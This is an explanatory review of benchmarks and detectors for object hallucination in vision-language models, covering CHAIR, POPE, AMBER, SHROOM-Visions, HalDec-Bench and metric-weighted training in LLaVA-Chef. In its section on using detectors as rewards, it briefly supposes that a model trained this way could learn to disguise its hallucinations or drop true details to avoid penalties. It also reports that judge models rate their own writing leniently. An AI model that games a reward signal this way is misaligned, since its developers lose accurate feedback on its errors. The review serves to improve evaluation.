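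The results show why one metric is not enough to compare models. GPT-4V, the strongest model of 2023 in the test, invented 4.6% of the objects it mentioned, and Qwen-VL invented 5.5%. But 30.7% of GPT-4V's responses contained an invented object, compared with 23.6% of Qwen-VL's. GPT-4V covered 67.1% of the objects and Qwen-VL 49.4%, so GPT-4V had more chances to make a mistake in each response. When Wang and colleagues cut responses off at different lengths, coverage and the share of responses with an invented object both tended to rise with length. A fair comparison would therefore compare error rates at the same coverage.

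AMBER still relies on matching words. The software that finds nouns may treat the colour orange as a fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object. The program also discards any noun not on the benchmark's list of objects. This removes words like "distance", but it also removes any invented object that the annotators did not list. AMBER checks descriptions only for whether objects exist, and tests attributes and relations with yes/no questions.

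### Yes/no questions

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) around yes/no questions, which remove the need to find objects in a text and the effect of caption length. For each of 500 MSCOCO photographs, they asked six questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?", three about objects that were present and three about objects that were not. They chose the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from those that most often appear with the objects in the photograph ("adversarial"). InstructBLIP answered 88.7% of the random questions correctly, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones. The decline fits the language-prior explanation, since the model more often answered yes about absent objects typical of the scene.

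The main score Li and colleagues report for POPE is F1, which combines precision and recall. A model can reach an F1 of 66.7% without using the image, by answering yes to every question. It then gets half the answers right, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to almost every question, and LLaVA did so for at least 95% of them.

This also undermines one argument for POPE. Li and colleagues tried four wordings of the question on LLaVA and found that F1 varied only between 66.7% and 68.7%, while CHAIR<sub>i</sub> varied far more. But a model that says yes to nearly everything will have an F1 near 66.7% however the question is worded. The test would be more convincing with a model whose answers depended on the image.

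AMBER scores its yes/no questions differently, calculating precision and recall for the answer "no", so a model that always says yes would score zero. mPLUG-Owl, which said yes to at least 96% of POPE's questions, had an F1 of 67–68% on POPE and 18.9% on AMBER. But the correct answer to all of AMBER's questions about whether an object exists is no, so a model could get a perfect score on that part by always saying no.

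### Why yes/no answers may not predict descriptions

InstructBLIP's results on POPE imply that it answered yes to about 45% of the adversarial questions about absent objects. In the same study, fewer than 4% of its short captions contained an invented object. Each POPE question requires an answer about an object the model did not choose, whereas a short caption can be limited to the objects the model recognises most clearly.

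Long descriptions create a different risk, because earlier sentences can make a typical but absent object seem likely. POPE doesn't test this, since the model answers each question separately. That may be why a model can do fairly well on POPE and still invent objects in most of its long descriptions.

Li and colleagues checked whether the models' yes-or-no answers about objects agreed with their captions. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions, and yes for all 664 objects that did appear. MiniGPT-4 was nearly as consistent. This shows that the answers and captions rarely conflicted, but not that a wrong "yes" leads to a wrong caption, since a model that answered yes to every question would easily pass the same check.

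Some methods appear to reduce hallucination when measured by POPE but increase it when measured by CHAIR. Yu and colleagues tested VCD, a decoding method that tries to subtract the language prior from the word probabilities. It raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE from 79.8% to 82.3%, but CHAIR<sub>s</sub> worsened from 47.6% to 55.0%. ICD, a similar method, raised POPE accuracy to 83.0% and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> to 56.2%.

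Description scores and yes/no scores are more closely related across very different models. Ranking the AMBER study's nine models by invented objects in descriptions and by yes/no F1 gives a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). CogVLM was the main exception, ranking third for descriptions and sixth for yes/no answers. So a yes/no score can help separate weak models from strong ones, but it is poor evidence that a particular change in training or decoding has made descriptions more accurate.

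*THRONE* (2024) measures hallucination in free descriptions separately from yes/no answers. Several language models vote on which objects are present according to each description. The paper found limited progress in reducing these hallucinations among 11 public models. It also argues that POPE underestimates errors even in yes/no answers, and provides a more complete set of questions.

### Errors in the labels

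Any of these measures can mark a correct answer as wrong if the labels are wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the images in POPE and found that mistakes in the MSCOCO labels were more common in some parts of the benchmark than in others. Correcting these mistakes noticeably changed the models' ranking.

*SpecLook* (2026) shows how much this matters for a recent system that answers some questions after a single look at the image and examines the image further for others. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of the single-look answers were wrong. Under RePOPE's corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were for questions dropped as too ambiguous, and 56 were real errors, so 98.0% of all single-look answers were right. These answers had passed the system's check for whether a further look was needed, so label errors probably make up a larger share of the 234 than of answers marked wrong in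 general. Still, POPE's original labels are no longer accurate enough to measure small improvements in good models.

*Measuring the Measurers* (2024) found that over 10% of the content in POPE and in AMBER's yes/no part was invalid, and attributes this to MSCOCO's annotations in both cases. That explanation is doubtful for AMBER, because Wang and colleagues took its images partly from an MSCOCO test set that has no public annotations, and had their own annotators label them. Any errors in AMBER are more likely to come from its own labeling.

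CHAIR uses the same MSCOCO labels as POPE, so it may count a correct mention of an unlabelled handbag as an error. The reference captions fill some of these gaps, but mostly for prominent objects. Long descriptions mention more small background objects, which are the most likely to be unlabelled, and this may partly explain their higher CHAIR scores.

### Objects outside a fixed list

Ben-Kish and colleagues introduced OpenCHAIR, which removes the limit of 80 categories. To build it, they had a language model write captions about varied objects, such as a toy dinosaur with a shovel, and an image generator draw a picture for each caption. The tested model describes each picture, and a program picks out the concrete nouns in its description. A language model then judges from the original caption whether the picture would contain each object, and any object without a positive answer counts as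 invented.

The method can detect an invented guitar, but the original caption is an incomplete record of the picture. One caption is "A man in a kayak paddling through a swamp." If the image generator also drew a bird, the method could count a correct mention of the bird as an error. It would also count a mention of a kayak as correct even if the generator had left the kayak out.

OpenCHAIR scores are much higher than CHAIR scores. BLIP-2, a captioning model from 2023, had a CHAIR<sub>i</sub> of 1.7% on MSCOCO and a rate of 26.7% on OpenCHAIR. Less familiar objects and incomplete captions probably each explain some of the difference, but how much each contributes can't be determined from these two figures alone. Models can also rank differently on the two metrics. The large version of BLIP invented slightly fewer objects than the base version by CHAIR<sub>i</sub> (2.3% against 2.6%), but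 more by OpenCHAIR (27.0% against 22.7%).

*ALOHa* (2024) checks captions of real images for invented objects. A language model extracts the objects from a caption, and a program pairs them with objects from the reference captions and an object detector so that the total similarity in meaning is as high as possible. An object with no close match is probably invented. Comparing meanings lets "sofa" match "couch" without a list of synonyms. However, the metric can miss a wrong object that is close in meaning to a real one, such as a fork in place of a spoon.

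CCEval keeps CHAIR's formulas but uses GPT-4 to find the objects in the text. Nguyen and colleagues used it on Visual Genome, a dataset with more labelled objects per image than MSCOCO. InstructBLIP invented 22.3% of the objects it mentioned on Visual Genome, and 72.0% of its descriptions contained at least one invented object. The corresponding CHAIR scores on MSCOCO were 25.8% and 59.1%. The rate per object was lower on Visual Genome but the rate per description was higher, as one would expect if CCEval finds more objects in each description. A language model can recognize that "people" in an empty park are hypothetical, but it can also overlook objects, and scores may change when its developer updates it.

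### Checking separate statements

The measures above all treat a description as a list of objects. FaithScore (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to break the description into short statements and another model to check each statement against the image. The score is the share of statements that the image supports. FaithScore can therefore check attributes and relations in free text as well as objects, and it needs no labels or reference captions.

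The score depends on how the text is divided into statements. For example, the caption "a woman in a red coat sits on a green bench" contains six statements: there is a woman, there is a coat, the coat is red, there is a bench, the bench is green, and the woman is sitting on the bench. If the photograph has no bench, the last three are false and the score is 0.5, although the captioning model invented only one object. The model that checks the statements may also have a language prior and accept the bench because benches are common in such scenes.

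HalFscore measures omissions as well as errors. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PerturboLLaVA*, selected 1,000 images with detailed human descriptions. GPT-4o converts both the human description and the model's into triplets, such as "clock, on, wall" or "mirror, is, pink", which together form a graph of concepts. GPT-4o then matches the two graphs. Precision is the share of the model's concepts that match, recall is the share of the human description's concepts that the model included, and the final score combines them:

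$$\text{HalFscore}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose the human description has 20 concepts. A model that mentions ten, of which eight match, has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.40 and a HalFscore of 0.53. A model that mentions only three, all correct, has a HalFscore of 0.26. The score discourages short, safe answers, but it can also rise while precision falls, so anyone interested in invented content needs to see precision separately.

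Chen and colleagues define a hallucination as a concept that contradicts the human description. However, their formula for precision counts every unmatched concept as a hallucination, including true details that the description omits. Dense descriptions make this less common but can't rule it out.

### Results for newer models

Most of the CHAIR, POPE and AMBER scores above are for models from 2023 and are little help in judging current ones. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for newer models. Its benchmark, UniHall, has 2,170 questions, some yes/no and some open-ended. The table shows the share of answers containing a hallucination in the three categories that concern objects.

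| Model | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0% | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5% | 27.8% | 27.0% |

Zhou and colleagues drew on benchmarks designed to provoke hallucinations and edited some images to make the questions harder, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary captions. But newer models clearly do hallucinate, especially about attributes and relations, which CHAIR ignores.

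Surprisingly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small and older model, did best on existence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a focus on complex reasoning in newer models can weaken their attention to the image. The scoring may also help explain this result. It counts an answer as a hallucination if it matches one of the wrong answers that annotators wrote in advance. According to the published formula, an invention that matches none of them is not counted.

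Longer answers are also more likely to be included in this count. When Zhou and colleagues split answers into separate claims and checked each one, Gemini no longer seemed much more prone to invent things than GPT. Length can therefore distort comparisons between recent models, much as it distorted CHAIR scores for 2023 models.

### Similarity between image and text

CLIPScore needs neither labels nor reference captions. It uses CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text, to convert the image and its caption into vectors. The score is based on the cosine similarity between the two vectors, so it is high if the caption as a whole fits the image. Because a single vector represents the whole caption, it may change very little when one detail is wrong.

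Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, tested CLIPScore on OHD-Caps, where the task is to pick the one caption without hallucinations from a set. On the MSCOCO images, CLIPScore ranked the correct caption first only 22.6% of the time. In one case, a caption that added a car and a chair to a street scene scored higher than the correct one. CLIPScore did much better on FOIL, but there the choice was between only two captions.

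Oh and Hwang's own version, F-CLIPScore, also scores each noun separately. For a sentence *s* with *N* nouns *n<sub>i</sub>*, it is the average

$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(s)=\frac{\text{CLIPScore}(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}(n_i)}{N+1}$$

An invented chair now adds a low score to the average. Accuracy rose to 62.2% with the same CLIP model, which suggests that much of the necessary information was already in the image vector. But the nouns don't capture colours or relations, and in a description with 20 nouns, one invented object would barely change the average. Neither version counts the wrong objects unless a developer sets a threshold for individual nouns.

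### The measures compared

| Measure | What it counts | Ground truth | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | Invented objects, or captions that contain one | MSCOCO labels and reference captions | Objects outside 80 categories, attributes, relations, numbers, omissions |
| POPE | Wrong yes/no answers about objects | MSCOCO labels | Inventions in free descriptions |
| AMBER | Invented objects and coverage, plus yes/no answers | Its own annotations | Unlisted objects; attributes and relations in descriptions |
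| OpenCHAIR | Invented objects of any kind | The caption behind a generated image | Differences between caption and image; attributes and relations |
| ALOHa | Objects with no close match | Reference captions and detected objects | Wrong objects that resemble real ones in meaning |
| CCEval | Invented objects found by GPT-4 | Dataset labels and descriptions | Unlabelled objects, attributes, relations |
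| FaithScore | Unsupported statements | The image, as judged by another model | Omissions; errors the judging model shares |
| HalFscore | Unmatched and omitted concepts | Detailed human descriptions | True details missing from the description |
| CLIPScore | Overall fit, not errors | The image | Single wrong details |
| F-CLIPScore | Average fit of the sentence and its nouns | The image | Attributes, relations, single errors in long texts |

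## How well automatic detectors agree with human annotators

A metric such as CHAIR gives a model one score over many images, while a detector identifies which words in a particular text are hallucinated. Researchers test a detector by comparing the words it marks with the words people mark after looking at the image.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on a blue sofa, with no lamp, and a model writes "Two dogs sleep on a red sofa beside a lamp". An annotator marks "red" and "lamp", which total seven characters, and a detector marks "red sofa", which is eight characters with the space. Both marked the three characters of "red". The detector's precision, the share of its marked characters that the annotator also marked, is 3/8. Its recall, the share of the annotator's marked characters that it also marked, is 3/7. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of characters that both marked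 by the number that at least one of them marked, which gives 3/12, or 0.25. If the detector had also marked "lamp", it would have found both errors, but its IoU would be only 7/12, or 0.58, because it also marked "sofa".

### How detectors work

Some detectors use signals from inside the model that wrote the text. *MetaToken* (Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk, 2024) computes 42 numbers for each object the model mentions. These include the probability the model gave to the word, how widely it spread its probability over other words, how often the caption mentions the object, and how much each of the model's 32 attention heads drew on the image. Attention heads are components that control how strongly each part of the input influences the next word. A small classifier then learns to use these numbers to tell invented objects from real ones.

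MetaToken's results are AUROC scores, the chance that the detector rates a random invented object as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. For four open models from 2023, it reached 89–91% on MSCOCO photographs, compared with 67–73% using the word's probability alone. But the labels came from CHAIR, not human annotators, so these figures measure agreement with CHAIR, including its mistakes. The method covers only objects, and it needs internal values that developers of closed models don't usually release.

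Another approach is to train a separate model to label every word. For *HalLoc*, GPT-4 inserted false details into about 142,000 correct texts, and a small image-and-text model learned to find them. On captions averaging 58 words, its F1 ranged from 0.64 to 0.76 across error types and was 0.71 overall, compared with 0.17 for a detector based on LLaVA's word probabilities. Both detectors scored 0.95 on one-word answers, but about 91% of the words in that part of the dataset are invented, so marking every word would score equally well.

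In a sample of these texts, crowd workers confirmed that 91% of the inserted details were false. The bigger problem is that GPT-4 inserted the errors. The detector may have partly learned to recognize the style of GPT-4's insertions, and it could do worse on errors that models make unprompted.

A third option is to have another vision-language model judge the text against the image. This model needs no special training and can be used to check for any type of error. But it takes more compute to run, and it can make the same mistakes about an image as the model that wrote the text.

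### How people marked the texts for SHROOM-Visions

The largest recent comparison of such detectors with human annotations is SHROOM-Visions 2026, a shared task in which 27 teams made 623 submissions. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset it used, SHEEP, which has 20,000 texts split equally among English, French, Italian and Chinese. Five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, generated 18,400 of the texts in answer to questions about photographs. Many of the questions have a false premise or concern an unusual object, such as a three-legged cat, so errors are more frequent than in ordinary use.

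The researchers chose half of the model-written texts at random. They used Gemma 3 as a judge to select the other half, to include more of the rarer types of error. People wrote the remaining 1,600 texts and deliberately included mistakes.

Three annotators, mostly university students, marked each text. The guidelines asked them to highlight only the characters that would have to change to make the answer correct, and to assign each span to one of five types:

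- invention, for something that is not in the image
- mischaracterisation, for something that is in the image but wrongly described
- misreading of visible text
- miscounting
- other

Annotators often disagreed about whether a text contained any hallucination. Mickus and colleagues report agreement of 0.41 on the random texts, 0.46 on the pre-selected ones and 0.57 on the human-written ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two possible answers, this means two annotators agreed on about 70%, 73% and 78% of the texts, respectively.

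Annotators agreed less on which words were wrong. On the pre-selected texts, the average IoU between two annotators was 0.42, or 0.31 when a match also required the same error type. On all model-written texts, it ranged from 0.35 in English to 0.43 in Italian and Chinese.

### Results of the shared task

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li et al., 2026) describes the task and its results. Teams had about 15,100 annotated texts for training. The test set had 4,898 texts, including all the human-written ones, and the organisers kept its labels private. Systems had to give the probability that each character belonged to a hallucination and name the type of each hallucinated span.

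The organisers used three scores:

- **Correlation** compares the ranking of characters by the system's probabilities with their ranking by the share of annotators who marked them.
- **Labelled correlation** does the same for each type of error separately and averages the results.
- **IoU** ignores type and confidence. It treats a character as marked if even one annotator marked it, or if the system gave it any probability above zero.

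If no annotator marked anything in a text, a system scores 1 for leaving it unmarked and 0 otherwise. A baseline that never marks anything therefore scores 1 on these texts. The table shows the baseline's IoU beside the results of the system with the highest labelled correlation in each language.

| Language | Top system | Correlation | Labelled correlation | IoU | IoU for marking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
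| English | TÜRKSAT | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| French | vroom-vroom | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Italian | vroom-vroom | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Chinese | vroom-vroom | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The vroom-vroom team fine-tuned vision-language models to insert annotations around each invented span in the text. TÜRKSAT had several large models judge each text, then trained smaller Qwen models to reproduce their judgments. Scores are highest for Chinese, but more of its test texts have no marked spans (26%, compared with 15–17% in the other languages), which alone could explain the difference.

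The top IoU scores are slightly above the overlap between two annotators, but this doesn't mean that the systems outperform people, because systems are scored against the combined marks of all three annotators, while each person is compared with one other annotator. The similarity suggests that disagreement between annotators limits how high any system can score.

The organisers also supplied a baseline adapted from HalluShift++, which, like MetaToken, uses a model's internal signals to classify words. When Mickus and colleagues tested this method on SHEEP, its precision was between 0.18 and 0.27, so at least 73% of the tokens it flagged had not been marked by any annotator.

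Some teams did not use the image. The USP team's detector, which takes only the text as input, reached an IoU of 0.28 to 0.38, well above the score for marking no text as hallucinated. Certain kinds of wording are evidently associated with hallucinations in this dataset, and detectors that use the image may also rely on that wording.

Systems also missed many errors completely. On average they left 35% of the test texts unmarked, compared with 19% for the annotators.

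Vázquez and colleagues probably overstate how unstable the ranking is when they put TÜRKSAT anywhere from first to tenth in English. Their 95% interval for its IoU runs from 0.39 to 0.58, but ordinary resampling of the 1,201 English test texts could not give an interval extending more than about 0.03 on either side of the score. Small gaps between neighbouring systems could still be due to chance.

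### Which errors were hardest to find

The next table shows the F1 for each type of error, with the range across the four languages.

| Type of error | Average of all systems | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | 0.27–0.35 | 0.59–0.65 |
| Misread text | 0.19–0.21 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Mischaracterisation | 0.11–0.14 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Invention | 0.11–0.14 | 0.29–0.34 |
| Other | 0.01–0.05 | 0.12–0.24 |

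Apart from the small "other" category, invention and mischaracterisation were the hardest types to score well on. A detector has to identify the right type as well as the right words, and annotators often confused these two types. If a model calls a stool a bench, one person may see an invented bench and another a misdescribed stool. Miscounting is probably easier because a wrong number is usually a single word with an obvious label.

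### Errors that people wrote

Mickus and colleagues included human-written errors because a benchmark built from particular models' output may become outdated as new models replace them. Writers produced 400 answers in the style of a language model, each with one deliberate mistake that a reader could find by checking the image. The researchers machine-translated these answers into the other three languages and corrected the translations by hand.

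Human-written texts seem reasonable for comparing detectors. Mickus and colleagues tested ten vision-language models as judges in four languages. The judges' F1 scores on human-written texts correlated at 0.71 to 0.92 with their scores on the output of each of the five models. In the shared task, systems ranked similarly on the human-written and pre-selected texts, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.97. Agreement with the random texts was weaker, falling to 0.58 for labelled correlation in Chinese.

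Human-written texts are less suitable for estimating how many real errors a detector will find. In English, vroom-vroom had an IoU of 0.57 on human-written texts and 0.39 on random model output. When asked for the type of error in a whole text, Gemma 3 was right for 66% of the human-written texts and 46–57% of each model's texts. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if any one annotator had chosen it. The mistakes planted in human-written texts are probably easier to notice than the ones models make, although annotators still overlooked or rejected some.

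### Stronger models make errors that are harder to detect

The model-written texts in SHEEP all come from fairly small open models. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) includes captions by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025. Its dataset has about 104,000 sentences, some from captions by ten models and some from prompts for computer-generated images. Annotators labelled each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown, and the researchers left out the unknown ones. The researchers also reviewed a sentence themselves if one trusted annotator or any two annotators called it incorrect. They rechecked 539 sentences and found that 97% of the labels were right.

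Each detector received the image and one sentence, and rated the sentence's correctness from 0 to 100. The table gives each detector's AUROC in percent.

| Detector | ShareGPT captions | GPT-4o captions | GPT-5 captions | Gemini 3 Pro captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 53.5 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| Llama 4 (400B) | 81.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 |
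| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 |

ShareGPT, a captioning model from 2023, made errors in 26.6% of its sentences, and the best detectors recognised them fairly well. GPT-5 made errors in only 6.5% of its sentences, but these were much harder to detect. No detector in the study scored above 62.2 on Gemini 3 Pro's captions. This weakness does not show up in the usual tests. As a detector, GPT-5-mini scored 94.6 on FOIL's single-word errors but 69.7 on GPT-4o's captions.

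Identifying the exact words that were wrong was even harder. Saito and colleagues told several models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to locate it. The best model, Llama 4, had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.20 with the annotators' marks. Saito and colleagues did not report results on this test for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

As judges, GPT-4o and Llama 4 both gave higher ratings to sentences from the start of a caption, whether correct or not, although they saw each sentence alone. These tend to be general descriptions, which models may treat as safe. Opening sentences also contain fewer errors, but that can't explain why the incorrect ones got higher ratings too.

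Models were also lenient when judging their own writing. GPT-4o rated its own incorrect sentences higher than it rated Llama 4's. The smaller Llama 4 scored 59.9 as a detector on its own captions, while GPT-5-mini, a detector of similar overall strength, scored 73.0 on them. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 54.2 on its own captions is weaker evidence of this bias, because every other detector also did badly on them.

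Saito and colleagues tested models without special training as judges and looked at how high they rated incorrect sentences. The judges were worst at noticing wrong directions, such as a person facing left instead of right, and wrong numbers. In SHROOM-Visions, by contrast, miscounting was the easiest type of error to detect, possibly because many teams trained their systems on annotated examples and were scored on marking the right words. A system trained this way can learn that number words are often wrong without being able to count.

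### Where people disagree

Annotators can usually tell whether a clearly visible sofa is red or blue. Small details are harder to judge, and Saito and colleagues reviewed possible errors carefully because people overlook them. Agreement between annotators therefore does not prove that a text is correct.

Other disagreements would remain however carefully people looked at the images. Under the SHEEP guidelines, describing a photograph of a tropical beach as "a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination, because nothing in the image supports the country. The guidelines accept "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is visible, which relies on the annotator's general knowledge. If a caption says that a man "might be" a teacher, annotators are not supposed to mark the hedge, but they must still decide whether the image supports the claim. HalDec-Bench has annotators label claims about a smell or the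 wind "unknown", which excludes them from the scores. A detector that follows one benchmark's rules perfectly could therefore make errors under the other's.

Annotators can also agree that a text is wrong but disagree on how much of it to mark. In one French example from SHEEP, a model was asked what a black sheep was doing and answered that it was grazing with its head lowered. All three annotators labelled this an invention. One marked four short passages totalling 90 characters, another marked two passages totalling 111 characters, and the third marked the whole 168-character answer. The IoU between the first and the third is 0.54, although they identified the same mistake. Saito and colleagues based their main scores on whole sentences partly because marking spans is more subjective.

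### What a detector's errors would do in training

A developer who uses a detector as a reward trains the model on the detector's mistakes as well as its correct judgments. False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 76%, as Gemini 3 Pro had on GPT-5's captions, and its ratings for correct and incorrect sentences follow bell curves of equal width. If the developer sets the threshold so that it flags 20% of correct sentences, it will flag about 56% of incorrect ones. In 1,000 sentences with GPT-5's error rate, it would flag about 36 of the 65 incorrect sentences and 187 of the 935 correct ones. Penalizing every flagged sentence would penalize about five correct sentences for each incorrect one, and the model could avoid many penalties by leaving out true details.

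Fieback and colleagues found that false alarms can do harm in LURE, a method that blanks out suspicious objects in a caption and has another model rewrite it. LURE's own detector flagged 42% of the real objects in InstructBLIP's captions, and rewriting raised the share of hallucinated objects from 10.4% to 10.9%. MetaToken, set to catch 70% of hallucinated objects, flagged only 9% of the real ones, and rewriting then lowered the share to 9.8%. In mPLUG-Owl's captions, 30% of objects were hallucinated, and even flagging every object reduced the share to 12% because the rewriting model was much more accurate than mPLUG-Owl. False alarms therefore do the most harm when the original model is already fairly accurate.

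Random detector errors partly cancel out over many training examples, but systematic errors do not. If a detector scores opening sentences too favourably, training would do less to discourage hallucinations there. If the detector is a copy of the model being trained, it will tend to miss that model's hallucinations. And if a detector relies on wording, the model might learn to phrase its hallucinations differently instead of producing fewer.

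Combining judges helps somewhat. When Saito and colleagues averaged the ratings of Llama 4 and GPT-5-mini, AUROC was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher than with the better judge alone for seven of eight captioning models. But averaging can't remove a bias that the judges share, and both GPT-4o and Llama 4 favoured opening sentences.

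## Experiments that weight the training loss by a metric

Weighting the loss is the easiest way to bring a metric into training, because it keeps the reference texts and the cross-entropy loss. Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute used it in 2024 to train LLaVA-Chef, a version of the open model LLaVA that writes cooking instructions from a photograph of a dish, its title, a list of ingredients, or a combination of these.

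### The penalty in LLaVA-Chef

LLaVA-Chef was trained in four stages. The first refined the step that converts food images into the language model's format, and the second fine-tuned the whole model on recipes. The third trained it on a wide variety of prompts so that it could handle different requests. The last added a penalty meant to improve the language of the recipes.

The penalty uses the metric shortfalls for BLEU and ROUGE-L, which are their distances from a perfect score of 1:

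$$L_{\text{bleu}} = 1-\text{BLEU},\qquad L_{\text{rougeL}} = 1-\text{ROUGE-L}$$

Both numbers are high when the model's recipe is unlike the reference. The developers combine them into a weight, *L*<sub>BR</sub>, and the final loss is *L*<sub>BR</sub> times the cross-entropy loss. If the weight is to penalise poor recipes, as they describe, it has to rise as the scores fall. The printed equation has the opposite effect:

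$$L_{BR} = (1-L_{\text{bleu}})+(1-L_{\text{rougeL}}) = \text{BLEU}+\text{ROUGE-L}$$

Subtracting each shortfall from 1 gives the original score, so a poor recipe gets a smaller loss than a good one. Adding the two shortfalls directly would match the description. The table shows the weight under both readings for a recipe with scores close to LLaVA-Chef's averages and for a much worse one.

| Recipe | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Weight as printed | Weight as described |
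|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.167 | 0.241 | 0.41 | 1.59 |
| Poor | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.88 |

The printed version, which works against its stated purpose, would also have a stronger effect than the version described. As printed, the average recipe counts for 3.4 times as much as the poor one. As described, the poor recipe counts for only 18% more than the average one, because both scores are so low that almost every recipe has a weight between 1.5 and 2.

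The printed equation may contain an error that isn't in the training code. The scores after this stage can't show which weight the code used, because training with either one still moves the model towards the reference recipes and could raise its scores.

### What a weight can change

BLEU and ROUGE-L depend on finished words. A tiny change in the model's parameters shifts its probabilities a little but almost never changes which words it writes, so the score stays the same and has no useful gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the parameters). For a weight *w* calculated from such a score, and model parameters *θ*,

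$$\nabla_\theta\,(w\cdot L_{CE}) = w\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{CE}$$

The weight makes the step longer or shorter and leaves its direction alone.

Tiwari, Sinan and colleagues (2023), in *Hi Model, generating "nice" instead of "good" is not as bad*, had this problem with text-only dialogue models. They first added a similarity score to the cross-entropy loss, but the added term vanished from the gradient, so the result was equivalent to cross-entropy alone. They then multiplied the loss by 1 minus the score, which does have an effect, and gave the same rescaled gradient as above.

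The effect on individual words is easiest to see one position at a time. Before a model has probabilities it has a raw score *z<sub>k</sub>* for each word *k* in its vocabulary. The gradient of the weighted loss with respect to that raw score is

$$w\,(q_k-\mathbf{1}[k=a_t])$$

where *q<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of word *k*, *a<sub>t</sub>* is the reference word at this position, and the bracketed term is 1 for the reference word and 0 for every other. Training lowers the raw scores of words with a positive gradient and raises those with a negative one.

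Suppose the reference recipe contains "stir in the onions". After "stir in the", the model gives "walnuts" a probability of 0.4, "onions" 0.3 and "vegetables" 0.1. With a weight of 1, the gradients for these words are 0.4, −0.7 and 0.1. With a weight of 1.88, they are 0.75, −1.32 and 0.19. Training makes "walnuts" and "vegetables" less likely only because neither is the reference word, even though "vegetables" would be a true description of onions. The weight scales both corrections by the same factor, regardless of whether the word is true.

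Often the loss doesn't directly penalize the invented phrase. Suppose the model finishes its recipe with "garnish with chopped walnuts" and the reference has no garnish. During training, the model always predicts the next word from the preceding words of the reference, so it never has to predict what follows "garnish with chopped". The garnish can affect training only through the recipe's overall score, which changes the weight on every word of the reference, including "preheat" and "the".

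An invented ingredient doesn't change the weight much either. For example, a 100-word recipe might have the average scores above and share half of its single words with a reference of the same length. If an invented ingredient replaces one matching word in a passage where no longer sequence matched, BLEU falls by about 0.001 and ROUGE-L by at most 0.01. The weight as described then rises from 1.59 to 1.60.

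Weights can still change what a model learns, because doubling an example's weight is much like showing it twice as often. Suppose that 60% of the recipes for similar-looking dishes use butter, 40% use oil, and the model always writes butter. Its output then matches the butter recipes well and the oil recipes badly. Without weights, the loss is lowest when the model gives butter a probability of 60%. If the butter recipes get the weights in the upper row of the table and the oil recipes get those in the lower row, the loss is lowest at 56% with the weight as described and at 84% with the weight as printed.

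These percentages are only illustrative, because the weights would change during training as the model's output changed. But they suggest a connection with the language prior. A weight that grows with the shortfall pulls the model slightly towards less typical references, while one that grows with the score pulls it towards typical ones and could strengthen the habit of adding the usual ingredient.

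Weighting the loss would have very little effect if all examples had the same weight. Common training algorithms such as Adam divide each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients, which cancels most of any constant multiplier. The weight described here varies so little between recipes that a large part of it acts as a constant multiplier.

### What happened to LLaVA-Chef's scores

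After the penalty stage, CIDEr on 50,507 test recipes rose from 0.176 to 0.216, and SacreBLEU, a standardised implementation of BLEU, rose from 0.09 to 0.167. The larger gain was in SacreBLEU, which is closely related to a score included in the penalty. The model also received more training in this stage, which tends to raise such scores by itself, so the before-and-after difference does not isolate the penalty's effect. Isolating it would require a comparison with a copy of the model trained for equally long on the ordinary loss.

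The developers also tested the model on 1,000 recipes with only the photograph as input. This condition matters most for invented content because the model can't copy ingredients from its prompt. CIDEr fell from 0.016 to 0.011. Both values are so close to zero that the fall may mean very little, but there is no sign of improvement.

The penalty is unlikely to have helped much in this condition. A photograph of soup does not show the salt, the oven temperature or how long the onions cooked. The reference recipe includes all of these, so giving it a larger weight trains the model harder to supply details that the photograph doesn't show. Users want some of this guessing, but it is harmful when it adds an ingredient that conflicts with the dish in the picture or the list in the prompt. Measuring these conflicts would require comparing ingredients rather than wording.

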